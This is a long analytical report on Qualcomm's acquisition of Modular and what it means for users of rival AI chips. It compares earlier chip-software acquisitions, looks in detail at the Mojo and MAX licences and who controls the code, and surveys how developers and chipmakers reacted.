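Support for rivals' chips declined with version 2025.3 of Intel's tools, when Intel stopped supplying ready-to-install adapters for connecting SYCL programs to Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Users now had to download the source code and compile it themselves, a change Intel listed under "Known Issues and Limitations" in the release notes. Intel (2025) last updated its notes for a related 2025.3 toolkit on 4 November 2025, so the change came nearly three and a half years after the purchase.

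In *codeplay/oneapi nvidia plugin*, a thread on Intel's support forum, a user called CFR asked whether Codeplay still supported the Nvidia plugin. The download page offered nothing newer than version 2025.1, and choosing that version led back to the same page. Another user pointed to the release notes and had got the adapter working, but only by combining an older Intel compiler with a separately built component.

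A year later, Intel still offered the two adapters only as source code, and every GPU on its list of supported hardware was its own, according to release notes updated in October 2026 (Intel, 2026). The open-source edition of the compiler has also been available in ready-built Linux versions that include both adapters, so programmers willing to give up Intel's packaged edition can avoid building the adapters themselves. Rival chips still work with the compiler, but their owners have to do more setup than Intel's customers do.

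Intel probably did this because it was short of money, although it looks like favouritism. It was cutting costs across the company at the time, and it shut down its programme for promoting open source and archived a number of projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shutters open source evangelism program and archives key community projects*. One of those projects was an experimental library for Fourier transforms on Intel's own GPUs, which Intel would have had good reason to keep if it were trying to put rivals at a disadvantage.

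Qualcomm's promise could fail in the same way. If its data-centre accelerators sell badly, Qualcomm could try to save money by cutting Modular's work on AMD's chips.

### Nvidia, Bright Computing and Slurm

In December 2025, Nvidia bought SchedMD, the main developer of Slurm, and promised to keep developing and distributing Slurm as "open-source, vendor-neutral software". Slurm decides which jobs run on which machines, and when, in a large computer cluster shared by many users. It helps run about 60 per cent of the world's supercomputers, by SchedMD's count, and AI companies including Meta and Anthropic use it for some of their work.

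Not everyone believed this. Five people in AI and supercomputing told Reuters they feared that Nvidia would subtly favour itself, for example by updating Slurm for its own chips before AMD's (Cherney and Nellis, April 2026). Several other experts were not worried yet but were watching. The doubters pointed to Bright Computing, which Nvidia bought in 2022. Bright's cluster-management software still works with other makers' chips, but the same people said it runs worse on them unless customers do extra work. Nvidia denies this and says the software supports nearly any cluster.

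The changes to Bright's prices are better documented. Before the sale, a licence typically cost hundreds of dollars a year for each machine, according to Dominic Daninger of Nor-Tech, a company that builds clusters and resells Nvidia's products. CRN's *Nvidia Bought Slurm's Creator* reports that in 2023 Nvidia merged Bright's software into its own product and began charging for each GPU. By late 2024, customers could get it only as part of a larger software suite, at $4,500 per GPU per year, or $36,000 for a machine with eight GPUs. The two prices aren't directly comparable because the suite includes other software and support, but customers who wanted only the cluster manager had to buy the whole suite.

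In May 2025 Nvidia released a free version, without support, for machines with up to eight GPUs. By then Nor-Tech had mostly moved its customers to other products. Daninger had also found the support worse after the sale, and he expected the same to happen with Slurm. Andy Lin of Mark III Systems, another Nvidia partner, disagreed and told CRN that the Slurm purchase was consistent with Nvidia's record of contributing to open source.

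Slurm's users have one protection that Bright's customers lacked. Slurm's licence, the GPL, lets anyone copy, change and publish the code, so Nvidia can't put the existing version behind a subscription. An independent version would still need people who understand the code, and Nvidia now employs most of the leading developers (daily.dev, *Nvidia's SchedMD acquisition puts open source AI scheduling under scrutiny*). One of them is Marshall Garey, who manages Slurm's releases. He announced version 26.05 in May as a SchedMD employee (Garey, 2026), and signed the announcement of the next update, *We are pleased to announce the availability of Slurm 26.05.1*, as an Nvidia engineer.

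Slurm's public releases have continued under Nvidia. SchedMD's *Slurm Versions 25.11.4 and 25.05.7 are now available* (2026) lists fixes to a component for Nvidia's hardware and to another that detects Amazon's AI chips. Fixing an existing component takes little effort, so this is only mild evidence of neutrality. An engineer who knows Slurm well suggested a harder test to Cherney and Nellis, which is to compare how quickly Nvidia adds support for the chips AMD planned to launch in late 2026 and for Nvidia's own networking products. Slurm's code is public, so anyone can check when Nvidia adds support for each.

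### Qualcomm and Arduino

Qualcomm made a similar promise when it agreed to buy Arduino in October 2025. The Italian company's cheap circuit boards and programming tools have introduced millions of students and hobbyists to electronics. Most Arduino boards use other companies' microcontrollers, the small chips that run a single device. Qualcomm said Arduino would keep its brand and tools and continue to support chips from many makers. The first board they launched together, the Uno Q, has a Qualcomm processor and a microcontroller from STMicroelectronics.

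A dispute over users' rights began the next month, when Arduino published new terms of service. Adafruit, an American company that designs and sells electronics for hobbyists, publicly attacked the terms for banning reverse engineering and for claiming a permanent licence over anything users uploaded. The ban upset many hobbyists because they had learned electronics by taking Arduino's designs apart. Arduino replied that the ban covered only its cloud services, that its open-source licences remained in force and that users still owned what they uploaded.

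Arduino's answer is convincing on the main point, because a company can't use new website terms to withdraw an open-source licence it has already granted. The dispute is still relevant to Modular, which also combines published code with a cloud service, because customers may be free to change the code but have far fewer rights over the service that runs it.

Arduino is weak evidence about whether Qualcomm will keep Modular's software neutral. Qualcomm gives up little by supporting STMicroelectronics' microcontrollers on a hobbyist's board, since its own business is in larger processors. But supporting AMD's accelerators could reduce its sales in the market where it most wants to grow.

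### How Modular compares

How an acquisition affects users of rival chips probably depends on whether the code was already open, whether the buyer needed those users, and whether outsiders could continue the work.

| Purchase | Code already open? | Did the buyer need rivals' users? | Could outsiders carry on? | Result for rival chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoAI (Nvidia, 2024) | TVM only | No | TVM yes, the service no | Service closed to everyone after about a month |
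| Codeplay (Intel, 2022) | Partly | Yes | Yes, with effort | Good support for over two years, then source code only |
| Bright (Nvidia, 2022) | No | No | No | Still supported; users dispute how well |
| SchedMD (Nvidia, 2025) | Yes | Only a little | Legally yes, but short of experts | No documented loss so far |
| Arduino (Qualcomm, 2025) | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No documented loss so far |
| Modular (Qualcomm, 2026) | Mostly published | Yes | Partly | Too early to tell |

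These five purchases are not a reliable guide to the odds for a sixth. Users of rival chips clearly ended up worse off after two of them, OctoAI and Codeplay. Even if the five were a random sample of all such purchases, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 5 and 85 per cent. The sample isn't random, because purchases that cause trouble attract more attention than those that change nothing. The two newest have also had little time to cause trouble, since Intel went on supplying Codeplay's packaged adapters for almost three years.

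The cases show how support can decline without a buyer breaking a promise or announcing that it is dropping a competitor's chips. OctoAI's customers lost a service, Bright's customers got a larger bill, and Codeplay's customers had to start compiling code themselves.

What survived depended most on whether the code was open. TVM and the SYCL adapters outlived the products built on them, while Bright's customers could only pay or switch to other software. But open code helps users of MAX less than users of Slurm. A volunteer could keep an old copy of Slurm running on AMD's machines with occasional repairs, but a copy of MAX without new kernels would soon fail to run the latest models at a useful speed, so whoever took it over would have to employ kernel writers. Modular has published much of its code, so a contractor could do part of this work, as HTEC did for the TPU.

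OctoAI's product was the most like Modular's, but Codeplay is the better guide to what Qualcomm might do because Intel, like Qualcomm, was a challenger that needed to attract Nvidia's users. Intel supported the adapters well for a while for that reason, but let support decline when money ran short. Qualcomm paid roughly fifty times as much for Modular as Intel did for Codeplay and has told investors that Modular is central to its plans, so a retreat would be more embarrassing. That offers some protection, but the money Qualcomm has already spent is not a good reason for it to keep paying the engineers.

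If Modular's support for AMD weakened the way Codeplay's did, the code for AMD's GPUs would remain public, but Modular would stop testing it and leave it out of the version customers install. AMD could then build and distribute its own packages if MAX's licence allowed it.

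## What the licences allow and who controls the code

MAX's licence allows AMD to build its own packages and give them to customers. However, AMD could not publish all of the source code behind them, because Modular has released its software under two very different licences. Mojo and MAX's kernels are open source, so AMD may do almost anything with them, but the core of MAX is only source-available.

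### Open source and source-available

An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code for any purpose, including competing with its author. A source-available licence lets people read the code, and sometimes change it, but restricts some uses. Mattermost, which makes workplace messaging software, allows free use of its source-available code for development and testing but requires an enterprise licence for production. Modular charges nothing for commercial use of MAX but restricts what people may publish.

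A customer on good terms with the owner may never notice the difference. It matters when the owner loses interest or starts to favour somebody else, because users of open-source code can develop their own copy in public, called a fork, without asking permission.

Modular opened its software in stages.

| Date | What Modular published | Kind of licence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Core of Mojo's standard library | Open source |
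| During 2025 | MAX's kernels, models and model server | Open source |
| November 2025 | The last of MAX's Python interface | Open source |
| 18 August 2026 | Mojo's compiler and tools | Open source |
| 22 October 2026 | MAX's graph compiler, runtime, and backends for CPUs and for Nvidia's, AMD's and Apple's GPUs | Source-available |

For most of this time the open parts depended on closed ones. In 2025 a developer could read and change a matrix kernel, but needed Modular's closed compiler to turn it into instructions for a chip. Modular had offered nightly builds of that compiler since March 2024 so that contributors could test their changes, but without the source code. MAX's Python interface also depended on closed code. Modular finished publishing the interface's source code in November 2025, and *Open-sourcing all of the MAX Python API* (Modular, 2025) lists modules named "driver" and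 "engine" among the newly published parts. The graph compiler and the backends underneath stayed closed for another 11 months.

Since Modular released the compiler in August 2026, developers have been able to build the whole Mojo language without using anything the company keeps private. The release therefore did more for users' independence than the 450,000 lines of open code Modular had counted the year before.

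### What Apache 2.0 grants

Modular's *Mojo🔥 is now open source!* (2026) announces that the compiler is now under Apache 2.0 with LLVM exceptions, the same terms Modular chose for the standard library in 2024. Apache 2.0 lets anyone change the code, sell it, and distribute it as source code or a compiled program. Anyone who distributes it must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed.

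Companies that modify code under Apache 2.0 don't have to publish their changes. Qualcomm could write a private version of the Mojo compiler that produces faster code for its Dragonfly accelerators, and Nvidia could do the same for its GPUs. The licence only guarantees continued access to the code that Modular has already published. Slurm's licence, the GPL, is stricter and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer its source code too.

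Apache 2.0 also covers patents, because someone with permission to copy a program could still be sued for using a method that its author has patented. Each contributor grants users a free licence to any of its patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe, alone or in combination with the rest of the project. A user who sues over a claim that the software infringes a patent loses the patent licences to that software. Apache 2.0 treats a company and its parent as one legal entity, so Mojo's patent licence arguably includes Qualcomm's patents as well as Modular's. That would be valuable to other chipmakers, since licensing patents is one of Qualcomm's main businesses.

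The LLVM project wrote the exceptions to solve two problems. The first is that a compiler copies small pieces of its libraries into the programs it builds, and under plain Apache 2.0 a developer who distributed such a program would have to include the licence and notices for those pieces. The exceptions remove that duty. Apache 2.0 never required developers to release their programs under an open-source licence, although FOSS Force describes the exceptions as freeing them from that requirement. The second problem is a possible conflict between Apache 2.0's patent terms and version 2 of the GPL, which covers the Linux kernel. If a court found such a conflict, the exceptions would let a developer who had combined code under the two licences drop the conflicting Apache terms. Modular presented this as a benefit in 2024, according to the summary in Plushcap's *The Next Big Step in Mojo🔥 Open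 Source*.

### MAX's terms before October 2026

MAX began under much tighter terms. Its August 2024 licence barred users from modifying the software or running hosted services that competed with Modular's (ScanCode LicenseDB, *MAX & Mojo Community License*, 2024). In April 2025 Modular relaxed the rules and made commercial use free on CPUs and Nvidia's chips (Modular, 2025).

When Qualcomm agreed to buy Modular, MAX was available under a Community License last changed on 20 March (Modular, 2026). Anyone could use the software for research and testing on any number of chips. Commercial production use was also free and unlimited on x86 and Arm processors and on Nvidia's GPUs. On all other accelerators, it was limited to eight devices in total, the number in one ordinary AI server. Customers who wanted to use more had to negotiate a licence.

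Modular was selling a way to escape dependence on Nvidia, but a customer could run MAX on 1,000 Nvidia GPUs for free and had to negotiate with Modular to use more than eight AMD GPUs in production. This probably made commercial sense. Nvidia's users could adopt MAX without risk, and Modular could charge them when they moved to cheaper hardware and had savings to share. But any fee weakened the incentive to switch. If Modular had charged the imaginary firm a third of its savings (an invented figure), the firm would have needed 25 months instead of 17 to recover the cost of switching.

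The Community License restricted new chipmakers even more. It banned reverse engineering and allowed products that included MAX to run only on hardware that MAX officially supported. A company that wanted to run such a product on its own chip had to ask in writing, and Modular could refuse for any reason. These terms were still in force when the sale closed, so for at least about three weeks a Qualcomm subsidiary could decide whether a competing start-up could use MAX in its products.

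On 18 August Modular announced that the licence no longer restricted the number or kind of devices. The rest of the old terms ended in October, when MAX became source-available with version 26.7.

### The MAX License of October 2026

Modular's *MAX License*, dated 21 October, lets anyone copy and change MAX for free and run it on any number of chips from any maker. A developer may also build MAX into a product, as long as the product does substantially more than MAX alone. The developer can choose the terms for its own part of the product, but the MAX part stays under Modular's licence.

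The main restriction is that developers may distribute changed versions of MAX only as object code, the machine instructions a compiler produces. As an exception, they may publish changed source code in a public copy of Modular's repository in order to contribute to a Modular project. An engineer at AMD can therefore publish a fix for the AMD backend while offering it to Modular, but AMD can't publish the source code of a rival version of MAX.

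Modular says the ban on publishing source code is needed to prevent fragmentation. If every chipmaker developed its own incompatible version, a program written for MAX on one chip might fail on the next, and the software would lose its main purpose. The danger is real, but the licence does little about it. AMD, Intel and start-ups could each ship an incompatible version of MAX in compiled form, but they couldn't publish the source code that would let somebody reconcile the versions. A rule that only versions passing a common test may use the name MAX would deal with incompatibility more directly. The ban is much better at preventing an independent public project, so it protects Modular's position at least as much as it protects compatibility.

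MAX's patent licence is also narrower than Mojo's. It covers MAX "as delivered to You by Modular", so a user who changes the software may lose some of the protection. The grant comes from Modular and does not mention its affiliates, which now include Qualcomm. Other clauses do mention them. In March, Modular reserved the right to use the data MAX collects about how customers run it. The October licence gives the same right to Modular "and its affiliates", for any purpose.

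That change could matter to AMD. Both versions describe the data MAX collects only in general terms such as "telemetry". If the data included speeds or failures on each kind of chip, a cloud company running MAX on AMD's newest GPUs might be giving Qualcomm information about a competitor's hardware. An information barrier for unreleased chips would also need to cover these records.

The licence gives users some security because it is perpetual unless they commit a material breach, and Modular can change the terms only for later releases. A firm that downloaded version 26.7 can keep using it on the October terms even if Modular makes version 27 expensive. Modular posted an FAQ with the release and scheduled a live session with Lattner and Davis for 10 November. These explanations help users see how Modular means to apply the licence, but in a dispute a court would start from the text.

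### Three users under the old and new terms

| User | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with 64 AMD GPUs in production | Eight free; a negotiated licence for more | Free |
| Cloud company selling inference | Free on Nvidia's GPUs; the limit of eight applied to other accelerators | Free on all chips, but the service must carry Modular's mark |
| Chip start-up with its own backend | Needed Modular's written permission | No permission needed; changes to MAX's core distributed as object code |

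The firm with 64 AMD GPUs already benefited in August, when the device limits ended, and it now has fewer obligations too. The March terms required every company that used MAX in commercial production to notify Modular, display "Powered by Modular" and let Modular use the company's name in marketing. The October licence requires a mark only from companies that offer MAX to other organisations as a hosted AI service. An insurer that uses MAX to answer its own policyholders' questions would not need one. It is less clear whether a company selling office software with a built-in chatbot would, because the licence doesn't define how much of a product must be AI for it to count as an AI service.

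The cloud company may now use Modular's own software to compete with Modular Cloud, which the 2024 licence had ruled out. In return, it must display the words or logo "Modular Accelerated". It must send Modular all material bearing the mark and get written approval before using it. Modular can change its brand guidelines at any time and can refuse or withdraw approval if the material doesn't follow them. If Modular refused, the company could not comply with the requirement to display the mark. Modular has little reason to refuse free advertising, and a court might not let it benefit from doing so, but a cautious company would get approval before buying the hardware.

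The chip start-up gained most. It no longer needs permission from a Qualcomm subsidiary to add its chip to the platform, and it can study the backends for Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs while writing its own. It may publish its Mojo kernels under any licence, since they can build on Apache-licensed code. If the backend requires changes to MAX's core, the start-up can give customers the result only in compiled form. If it can keep its code in a separate package that calls MAX, it could argue that the package isn't "based on (or derived from)" MAX and publish it freely, though lawyers have disagreed for decades about when such code counts as derived.

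It would be better to get the backend into Modular's official version, because the start-up would otherwise have to adapt its code to every new release. But Modular is starting with bug fixes and has promised to widen outside contributions to MAX only "over time", so a start-up with a whole new backend would probably need a separate agreement. The start-up would also be changing MAX to compete with Qualcomm, which is when the narrow patent licence protects it least.

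Under the new licence, MAX's core still keeps its own terms when it becomes part of another program, which is a problem for some open-source developers. Under the old terms, one developer asked about combining MAX with a program under the AGPL, a strict licence that requires the program's source code to be available even to people who only use it over a network. Modular replied in *General Licensing Question* that nobody could relicense its components under the AGPL, and that it couldn't judge compatibility in a forum. A developer who wants to publish everything under the AGPL would be safer using only the Apache-licensed parts.

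### Competing products and "AI-Derived Work"

Modular Cloud customers must also accept a separate contract, Modular's *Terms of Use* (2026). The version dated 17 August forbids them to use the hosted platform, or "any insights" from using it, to develop a competing product. A company planning its own inference service may read MAX's source code and build on it, but could break this contract by opening a Modular Cloud account to see how the service behaves.

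The contract also lets users publish benchmarks of the hosted platform only if they give enough detail for others to repeat them. This is a sensible standard, but Modular's own speed test of Gemma 4 would probably not have met it. The MAX License has no such rule, so anyone can download MAX, compare it on AMD's and Nvidia's chips, and publish the results.

The most unusual part of the August terms is the definition of an "AI-Derived Work". It covers anything that an AI system produces using Modular's code as training data, input or reference material, including translations into another programming language. Modular bans using AI to reverse engineer its software and create such works. The definition also covers clean-room engineering, a long-established way of copying what a program does without copying its code. One team studies the program and writes a description, and another team, which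 has never seen the code, writes a new program from the description. Copyright protects how a program is written, not the ideas in it, so a careful clean-room version normally doesn't infringe it. Under the August terms, that version would still count as derived if Modular's material had served as "inspiration", even indirectly.

Modular published the Mojo compiler the next day, under a licence that permits any derived works, whether a human or a machine writes them. The August terms probably don't restrict Mojo, although read literally they could, because they define Modular's property to include software it provides, and a person accepts them just by accessing its offerings. A court would probably apply the specific licence attached to the code over general terms for a website, for much the same reason that Arduino's new terms couldn't withdraw its open-source licences. The risk is slightly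 greater for someone with a Modular Cloud account, since people can agree by contract not to do things that a copyright licence allows. Anyone concerned about this can get Mojo from a third party, because Apache 2.0 lets every recipient pass it on.

The October licence is clearer and milder. In it, Modular accepts that Apache 2.0 prevails for the parts of MAX released under it, and that the MAX License does not narrow the rights Apache 2.0 grants. For the rest of MAX, users may not feed the code to an AI system to produce software that "reimplements or substitutes for" MAX, even if the result contains no copied code. They may use AI to read, explain and improve MAX, or to write software that works with it.

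The chip start-up could therefore ask a coding agent to study the AMD backend and write a similar one for its own chip, as an addition to MAX. It couldn't ask the agent to read the graph compiler and write a replacement in another language. An engineer who read the same code and wrote a replacement by hand would not break this clause, although copying too closely would still infringe Modular's copyright. The clause will be hard to enforce, because finished code seldom shows what an agent read before writing it.

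### Who decides what goes into the code

A licence determines what people may do with their own copies. It gives them no say over the official version, which most customers install. Modular runs the repository and decides which changes to merge.

Outsiders may propose changes to some parts of the code, but not to the compiler. Modular has accepted contributions to Mojo's standard library since 2024 and to MAX's kernels since 2025, and in October it opened the rest of MAX to bug fixes. In August it wrote that it wasn't ready for outside changes to the compiler and tools but aimed to accept them by the end of 2026. As of early December, that deadline had not passed. Modular gave AI coding as one reason for caution. An agent can write a plausible change to a compiler in minutes, and a senior engineer may then need a day to find what is wrong with it.

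Modular also argues that "small and tight-knit design teams (not committees)" are best at giving a language its character. The argument is fair for a language that only reached version 1.0 in August, and many successful languages began under one or two strong designers. It is less persuasive for hardware backends, because AMD's engineers know their own chips better than Modular's do, and letting them merge fixes to the AMD backend would not change Mojo's design.

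Modular also owns the names. Apache 2.0 grants no right to use trademarks, so a company that published its own version of Mojo would have to call it something else. Under a policy from November 2024, Modular lets licensees use its names and logos to promote their work with its products, but it can withdraw that permission at any time, for any reason. It also forbids uses that might harm its reputation. Most open-source projects protect their names, partly so that users can tell the official version from a copy. Here, though, Qualcomm controls names that competing chipmakers need to tell customers what their chips can run.

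The alliance programme could spread this control more widely. In August Modular said the programme would be open to hardware makers, model developers, cloud companies and data-centre operators, who would get "a direct role" in integrating and optimising MAX and would help shape its future. It did not mention votes, board seats or rights to merge code. In October Modular said the launch was a few months away. Consultation would help chipmakers learn what is coming, but Modular could still overrule the members even if they all agreed.

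Modular's website advertises the programme as "LLVM, but for AI", but LLVM is governed very differently from Modular. Engineers from competing companies, including chipmakers, earn the right to merge changes by contributing good work. Contributors keep the copyright in what they write, so no company could put the whole project under a new licence without asking a great many people. The LLVM Foundation, a non-profit, looks after money, events and servers, and leaves technical decisions to the contributors. Mike Edwards, a senior manager at Modular, sits on the foundation's board.

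PyTorch is the closer model for Qualcomm, because it too began as one company's project. Meta developed it and in 2022 handed it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that houses many shared software projects. AMD, Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined Meta on the first board. The board handles money and the PyTorch name, while a separate group of maintainers, who serve as individuals, decides on the code. Meta kept a great deal of influence because it employed many of the maintainers, but it gave up the power to act alone. Its competitors have since put a lot of engineers' time into PyTorch.

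Qualcomm could follow Meta's example and still lead the project, since it would keep employing most of the people who understand it. But it could no longer tie future versions to its own products, which would give AMD much more reason to contribute.

### If Qualcomm stopped work tomorrow

Suppose Qualcomm cancelled Mojo and MAX tomorrow and moved the engineers to other work, and a group of users wanted to continue in public.

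| Part | What the fork would have |
|---|---|
| Mojo's compiler, standard library and tools | All of the code, with the right to change and publish it |
| MAX's kernels, models, Python interface and model server | The same |
| MAX's graph compiler, runtime and published backends | The code, but no right to publish changed source |
| Backends for Dragonfly and Google's TPU | Nothing, unless Modular had published them first |
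| Modular Cloud | Nothing |
| The names Mojo and MAX | No right to use them for the fork |

Legally, the group could rename Mojo, publish it and accept changes from anyone, and programmers could keep using it to write kernels for other AI frameworks even if MAX disappeared.

The group could run and change its copies of MAX's central parts, the graph compiler and the backends, forever, but its members couldn't exchange their changes as source code. The licence allows a public copy with changes only as a way of contributing to a Modular project, and after the cancellation there would be no such project. If Modular also took down its repository, people who already had the code could keep using it, but the licence wouldn't clearly let them republish it for newcomers.

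A large company could work under these conditions. AMD could keep a private version, fix it and give customers compiled packages, and Apple could do the same for its own GPUs. But each would have to fix the same faults separately, and within a year or two their versions would probably diverge, causing the fragmentation that Modular designed its licence to prevent.

The group could instead replace MAX's graph compiler, either by connecting the open kernels to another framework's graph compiler or by writing a new one with MLIR, which is open source. Coding agents could help, but nobody could let them read MAX's graph compiler for this purpose, because the ban on AI-made substitutes would still apply. The group would also have to adjust kernels tuned to work with MAX's fusion and memory planning, and repeat much of its testing on every chip.

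People would be harder to replace than code. If one important new model appeared each month and needed eight special kernels, each taking three weeks to write, the group would have 288 weeks of kernel work a year, enough for about six full-time specialists. Work on the compiler, the server and bug reports would be extra. The group would also have to buy or borrow every kind of accelerator it meant to support, and persuade chipmakers to lend it new ones before launch. A few companies could easily afford this together, but volunteers couldn't. Some of the most knowledgeable candidates would be expensive to hire, because they would forfeit their Qualcomm shares by leaving before July 2030.

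Qualcomm could put the core of MAX under Apache 2.0 at any time, much as Intel's subsidiary Codeplay moved features of its discontinued compiler into an open-source one, but the MAX License doesn't oblige it to. Some companies that restrict their source code promise to make each version open source after a fixed period, which is at most four years under the widely used Business Source License. A promise with a four-year delay would be little help with MAX, since software that old couldn't run current models well. A promise to open the code as soon as Modular stopped maintaining it would be more useful to AMD, and would require nothing of Qualcomm as long as it kept the project going.

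## How developers and rival chipmakers responded

Some developers asked for firmer guarantees as soon as they heard about the sale. On Modular's forum, a user called monte wanted an independent body to look after Mojo, as the Rust Foundation does for the programming language Rust. Monte thought most programmers won't invest time in a language that its community doesn't control.

Comments like this are weak evidence of what people will do. A developer who condemns the sale may keep using Mojo, and a chipmaker that praises Modular on stage may not assign any engineers to it. Commenters are also not a representative sample of developers, because they already cared enough about Mojo to write about it. Qualcomm most needs to win over CUDA programmers who have never tried it.

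### Worries about Qualcomm

Before the sale, some people predicted that Mojo would be a "rug-pull", a project that attracts developers with promises it later breaks. The user monte trusted Lattner but pointed out that his promises don't bind Qualcomm, which answers to its investors. Qualcomm makes money from patents, so it might regret a permissive licence if Mojo proved valuable against competitors. It also makes chips, so it might tune Mojo for its own hardware first. Modular largely settled the licence question in August, when it published the compiler under Apache 2.0, but no licence can ensure that Qualcomm tunes Mojo equally for other companies' chips.

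In a second forum thread, *Open Source even after Qualcomm takeover?*, Kausch worried that Qualcomm had not had a "pro open-source image so far" and that Linux support for its laptop chips was still immature. Kausch also feared that hobbyists and tiny start-ups might lose free access to Mojo and MAX, and noted that MAX's licence would become odd once MAX supported Qualcomm's chips. The licence's eight-device cap would have applied to Qualcomm's own accelerators, but Modular removed the cap in August.

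Other developers worried that Mojo would stop growing as a general-purpose language. Modular has built it in phases, starting with fast kernels and leaving many features that ordinary applications need until later. One forum user feared that Qualcomm would delay the later phases to focus on running models on phones and other small devices. When Mojo reached version 1.0 in August, its roadmap still included asynchronous programming, pattern matching and unions, according to Techzine. Most matrix kernels don't need these features, so progress on adding them in 2027 will be a fair test of whether Qualcomm is funding a general-purpose language or mainly a kernel tool.

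The mood was similar on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where a thread about Modular's sale gathered 158 points in its first 13 hours. One commenter called Qualcomm "the worst outcome for Mojo". Another disagreed, citing Nuvia, a start-up whose processor designs Qualcomm bought and now uses widely. A third replied that the Nuvia purchase had brought long delays and a legal fight with Arm, which licenses chip designs. Nuvia is a poor guide to Mojo because Qualcomm wanted Nuvia's processors for its own products and did not need competitors to keep using them.

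Another person found the sale funny because Lattner had often argued that hardware companies fail at AI software. Someone replied that Qualcomm might have bought Modular for that reason.

### Hopes for money and wider reach

The main argument in favour of the sale was financial. A forum user called Yordan told monte that a language is expensive to maintain and needs partners. Yordan added that Python, Swift, React and PyTorch had all done well with large companies behind them, but monte pointed out that independent foundations now look after all of these except Swift. Both can be right, since PyTorch has a foundation and Meta still plays a role in the project.

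Another user thought the purchase might be "almost philanthropic", because Modular is so much smaller than Qualcomm. That seems unlikely, since Qualcomm paid $3.1 billion and told investors it needed the software for its data-centre plans.

Kausch and others also hoped to run Mojo on phones and laptops with Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips. At the Snapdragon Summit in Hawaii on 23 September, Lattner said Qualcomm would extend Modular's software from data-centre accelerators to Snapdragon PCs and other devices. Qualcomm has begun the work, according to 안 (2026), in *[스냅드래곤 서밋 2026] 퀄컴, 모듈러로 AI SW 통합…스냅드래곤까지 확대*, a Korean news report. Snapdragon support could bring in far more developers than Dragonfly, because many people own a Snapdragon phone or laptop and hardly anyone can experiment on a data-centre rack.

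### Modular's answers

Modular gave almost the same reply in both forum threads, saying it would still make Mojo open source in 2026 and would hold a community meeting to answer the other questions. By 10 August it had a session called "Ask Us Anything: Modular and Qualcomm", and Matus (2026), in *Mojo 1.0 release*, pointed other forum users to it. Lattner had made a broader promise in June, of "a new era in open software development for Qualcomm", in a post that the software blogger Tsai (2026) reproduced.

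Modular kept its promises about the code. It published the compiler eight weeks after the sale was announced. It began accepting outside changes in September, well before its end-of-year deadline, according to Linuxiac's *Mojo 1.1 Programming Language Opens Its Compiler to External Contributions* (2026). It also moved its internal list of compiler bugs to a public tracker, so outside programmers can see what needs fixing and propose fixes. But Modular has not created the independent foundation that monte asked for, and its own staff still decide which fixes to accept.

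Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, noted in August that Modular had kept a promise it first made in May 2023. He also wrote that Modular first intended its Mojo language to run all existing Python code, but by about August 2025 no longer treated this as essential. Willison now regards Mojo as a separate language with Python-like syntax, designed to make GPU programming as painless as possible. If he is right, Python programmers will find Mojo familiar to read but can't move their old programs into it without changes.

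Several developers said the closed compiler had been their main reason for not trying Mojo, so its release removed an obstacle. It also raised the suspicion that Qualcomm was giving away a compiler it didn't intend to maintain. The timing is poor evidence for this, since Modular had planned the release before the sale.

Some developers had bigger concerns than the licence. In *Mojo 1.0 Beta*, a Hacker News discussion from May, a commenter called pjmlp complained that Mojo still lacked a native Windows version. He added that Julia, an older language for scientific computing, was more mature, and that Nvidia already let programmers write GPU kernels in Python. Readers who replied to *Mojo 1.0* (Tsai, 2026) spent much of the discussion arguing about Swift, Lattner's earlier language. One called Swift an academic experiment. Another, who had not used Mojo, had the impression that it corrected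 some of Swift's mistakes.

### AMD

AMD has supported Modular more visibly than any other rival chipmaker, and most of that support began before the sale. Vamsi Boppana, who leads AMD's AI business, endorsed the company on Modular's website. The two companies also hosted a reception the night before AMD's AI developer day. The invitation, Modular's *Full Context*, offered a small group of founders and engineers a talk by Lattner on the cost of generating images with AMD's MI355X. Modular said the partnership gave organisations their first production-ready alternative to CUDA hardware, though Google's TPU customers might dispute that it was the first.

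AMD also listed Lattner as a speaker at its conference on 22 and 23 July, a month after the sale was announced. According to AMD's event page, *Build AI Systems That Scale at Advancing AI*, visitors could plan their schedules from the week of 8 June, so AMD had probably invited him before the sale became public. The listing is therefore weaker evidence of AMD's response to the sale than the conference date suggests.

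The August conference is better evidence because Qualcomm had owned Modular for three weeks by then. ServeTheHome identified the AMD executive on stage as Anush, evidently Anush Elangovan, who runs AMD's AI software, and called it a big step that AMD was joining the effort rather than treating Qualcomm as a competitor. AMD was at least willing to be seen helping Modular. But appearing on stage takes a chipmaker little effort, and AMD can treat Qualcomm as a competitor and still want good software for its own GPUs.

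AMD's July speaker list supports this more cautious reading. It also included the lead contributor to vLLM, a co-creator of SGLang and the chief technology officer of the PyTorch Foundation. AMD also planned classes on its own ROCm software, including lessons in moving programs from CUDA. AMD seems to support every project that might bring more work to its chips, so it would lose little by dropping Modular.

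AMD has much to gain if firms that now run MAX on Nvidia's GPUs can move to AMD's. NAND Research suggests that AMD may see Modular as a way to reach other companies' accelerators, but it is hard to see what AMD would gain from that.

### Nvidia, Intel, Amazon, Google and d-Matrix

Before the sale, Dave Salvator, a director at Nvidia, welcomed MAX's support for the company's chips in another endorsement on Modular's website. The endorsement was easy to give because the software offered Nvidia's customers one more way to use its GPUs. Nvidia would find it harder to endorse a competitor's plan to help those customers switch to other chips.

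Modular's August conference announcement quotes executives from Microsoft and d-Matrix, but nobody from Nvidia, Intel, Amazon or Google. This doesn't mean those four companies oppose Modular, because chipmakers seldom comment on software that a competitor owns. Modular's work on Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU isn't an endorsement from either company, because anyone who can rent a chip and learn enough about it can try to write a backend. The contractor HTEC wrote the TPU backend.

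A week before the sale became public, Modular announced conference speakers from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, and from Oracle's cloud business. The DeepMind speaker, Paige Bailey, works with developers who use Google's AI. Modular serves Google's open Gemma models, so Google has a reason to cooperate with it that is unrelated to the TPU. The invitation is therefore weak evidence of whether Google's chip designers would share details of a new TPU with a Qualcomm subsidiary.

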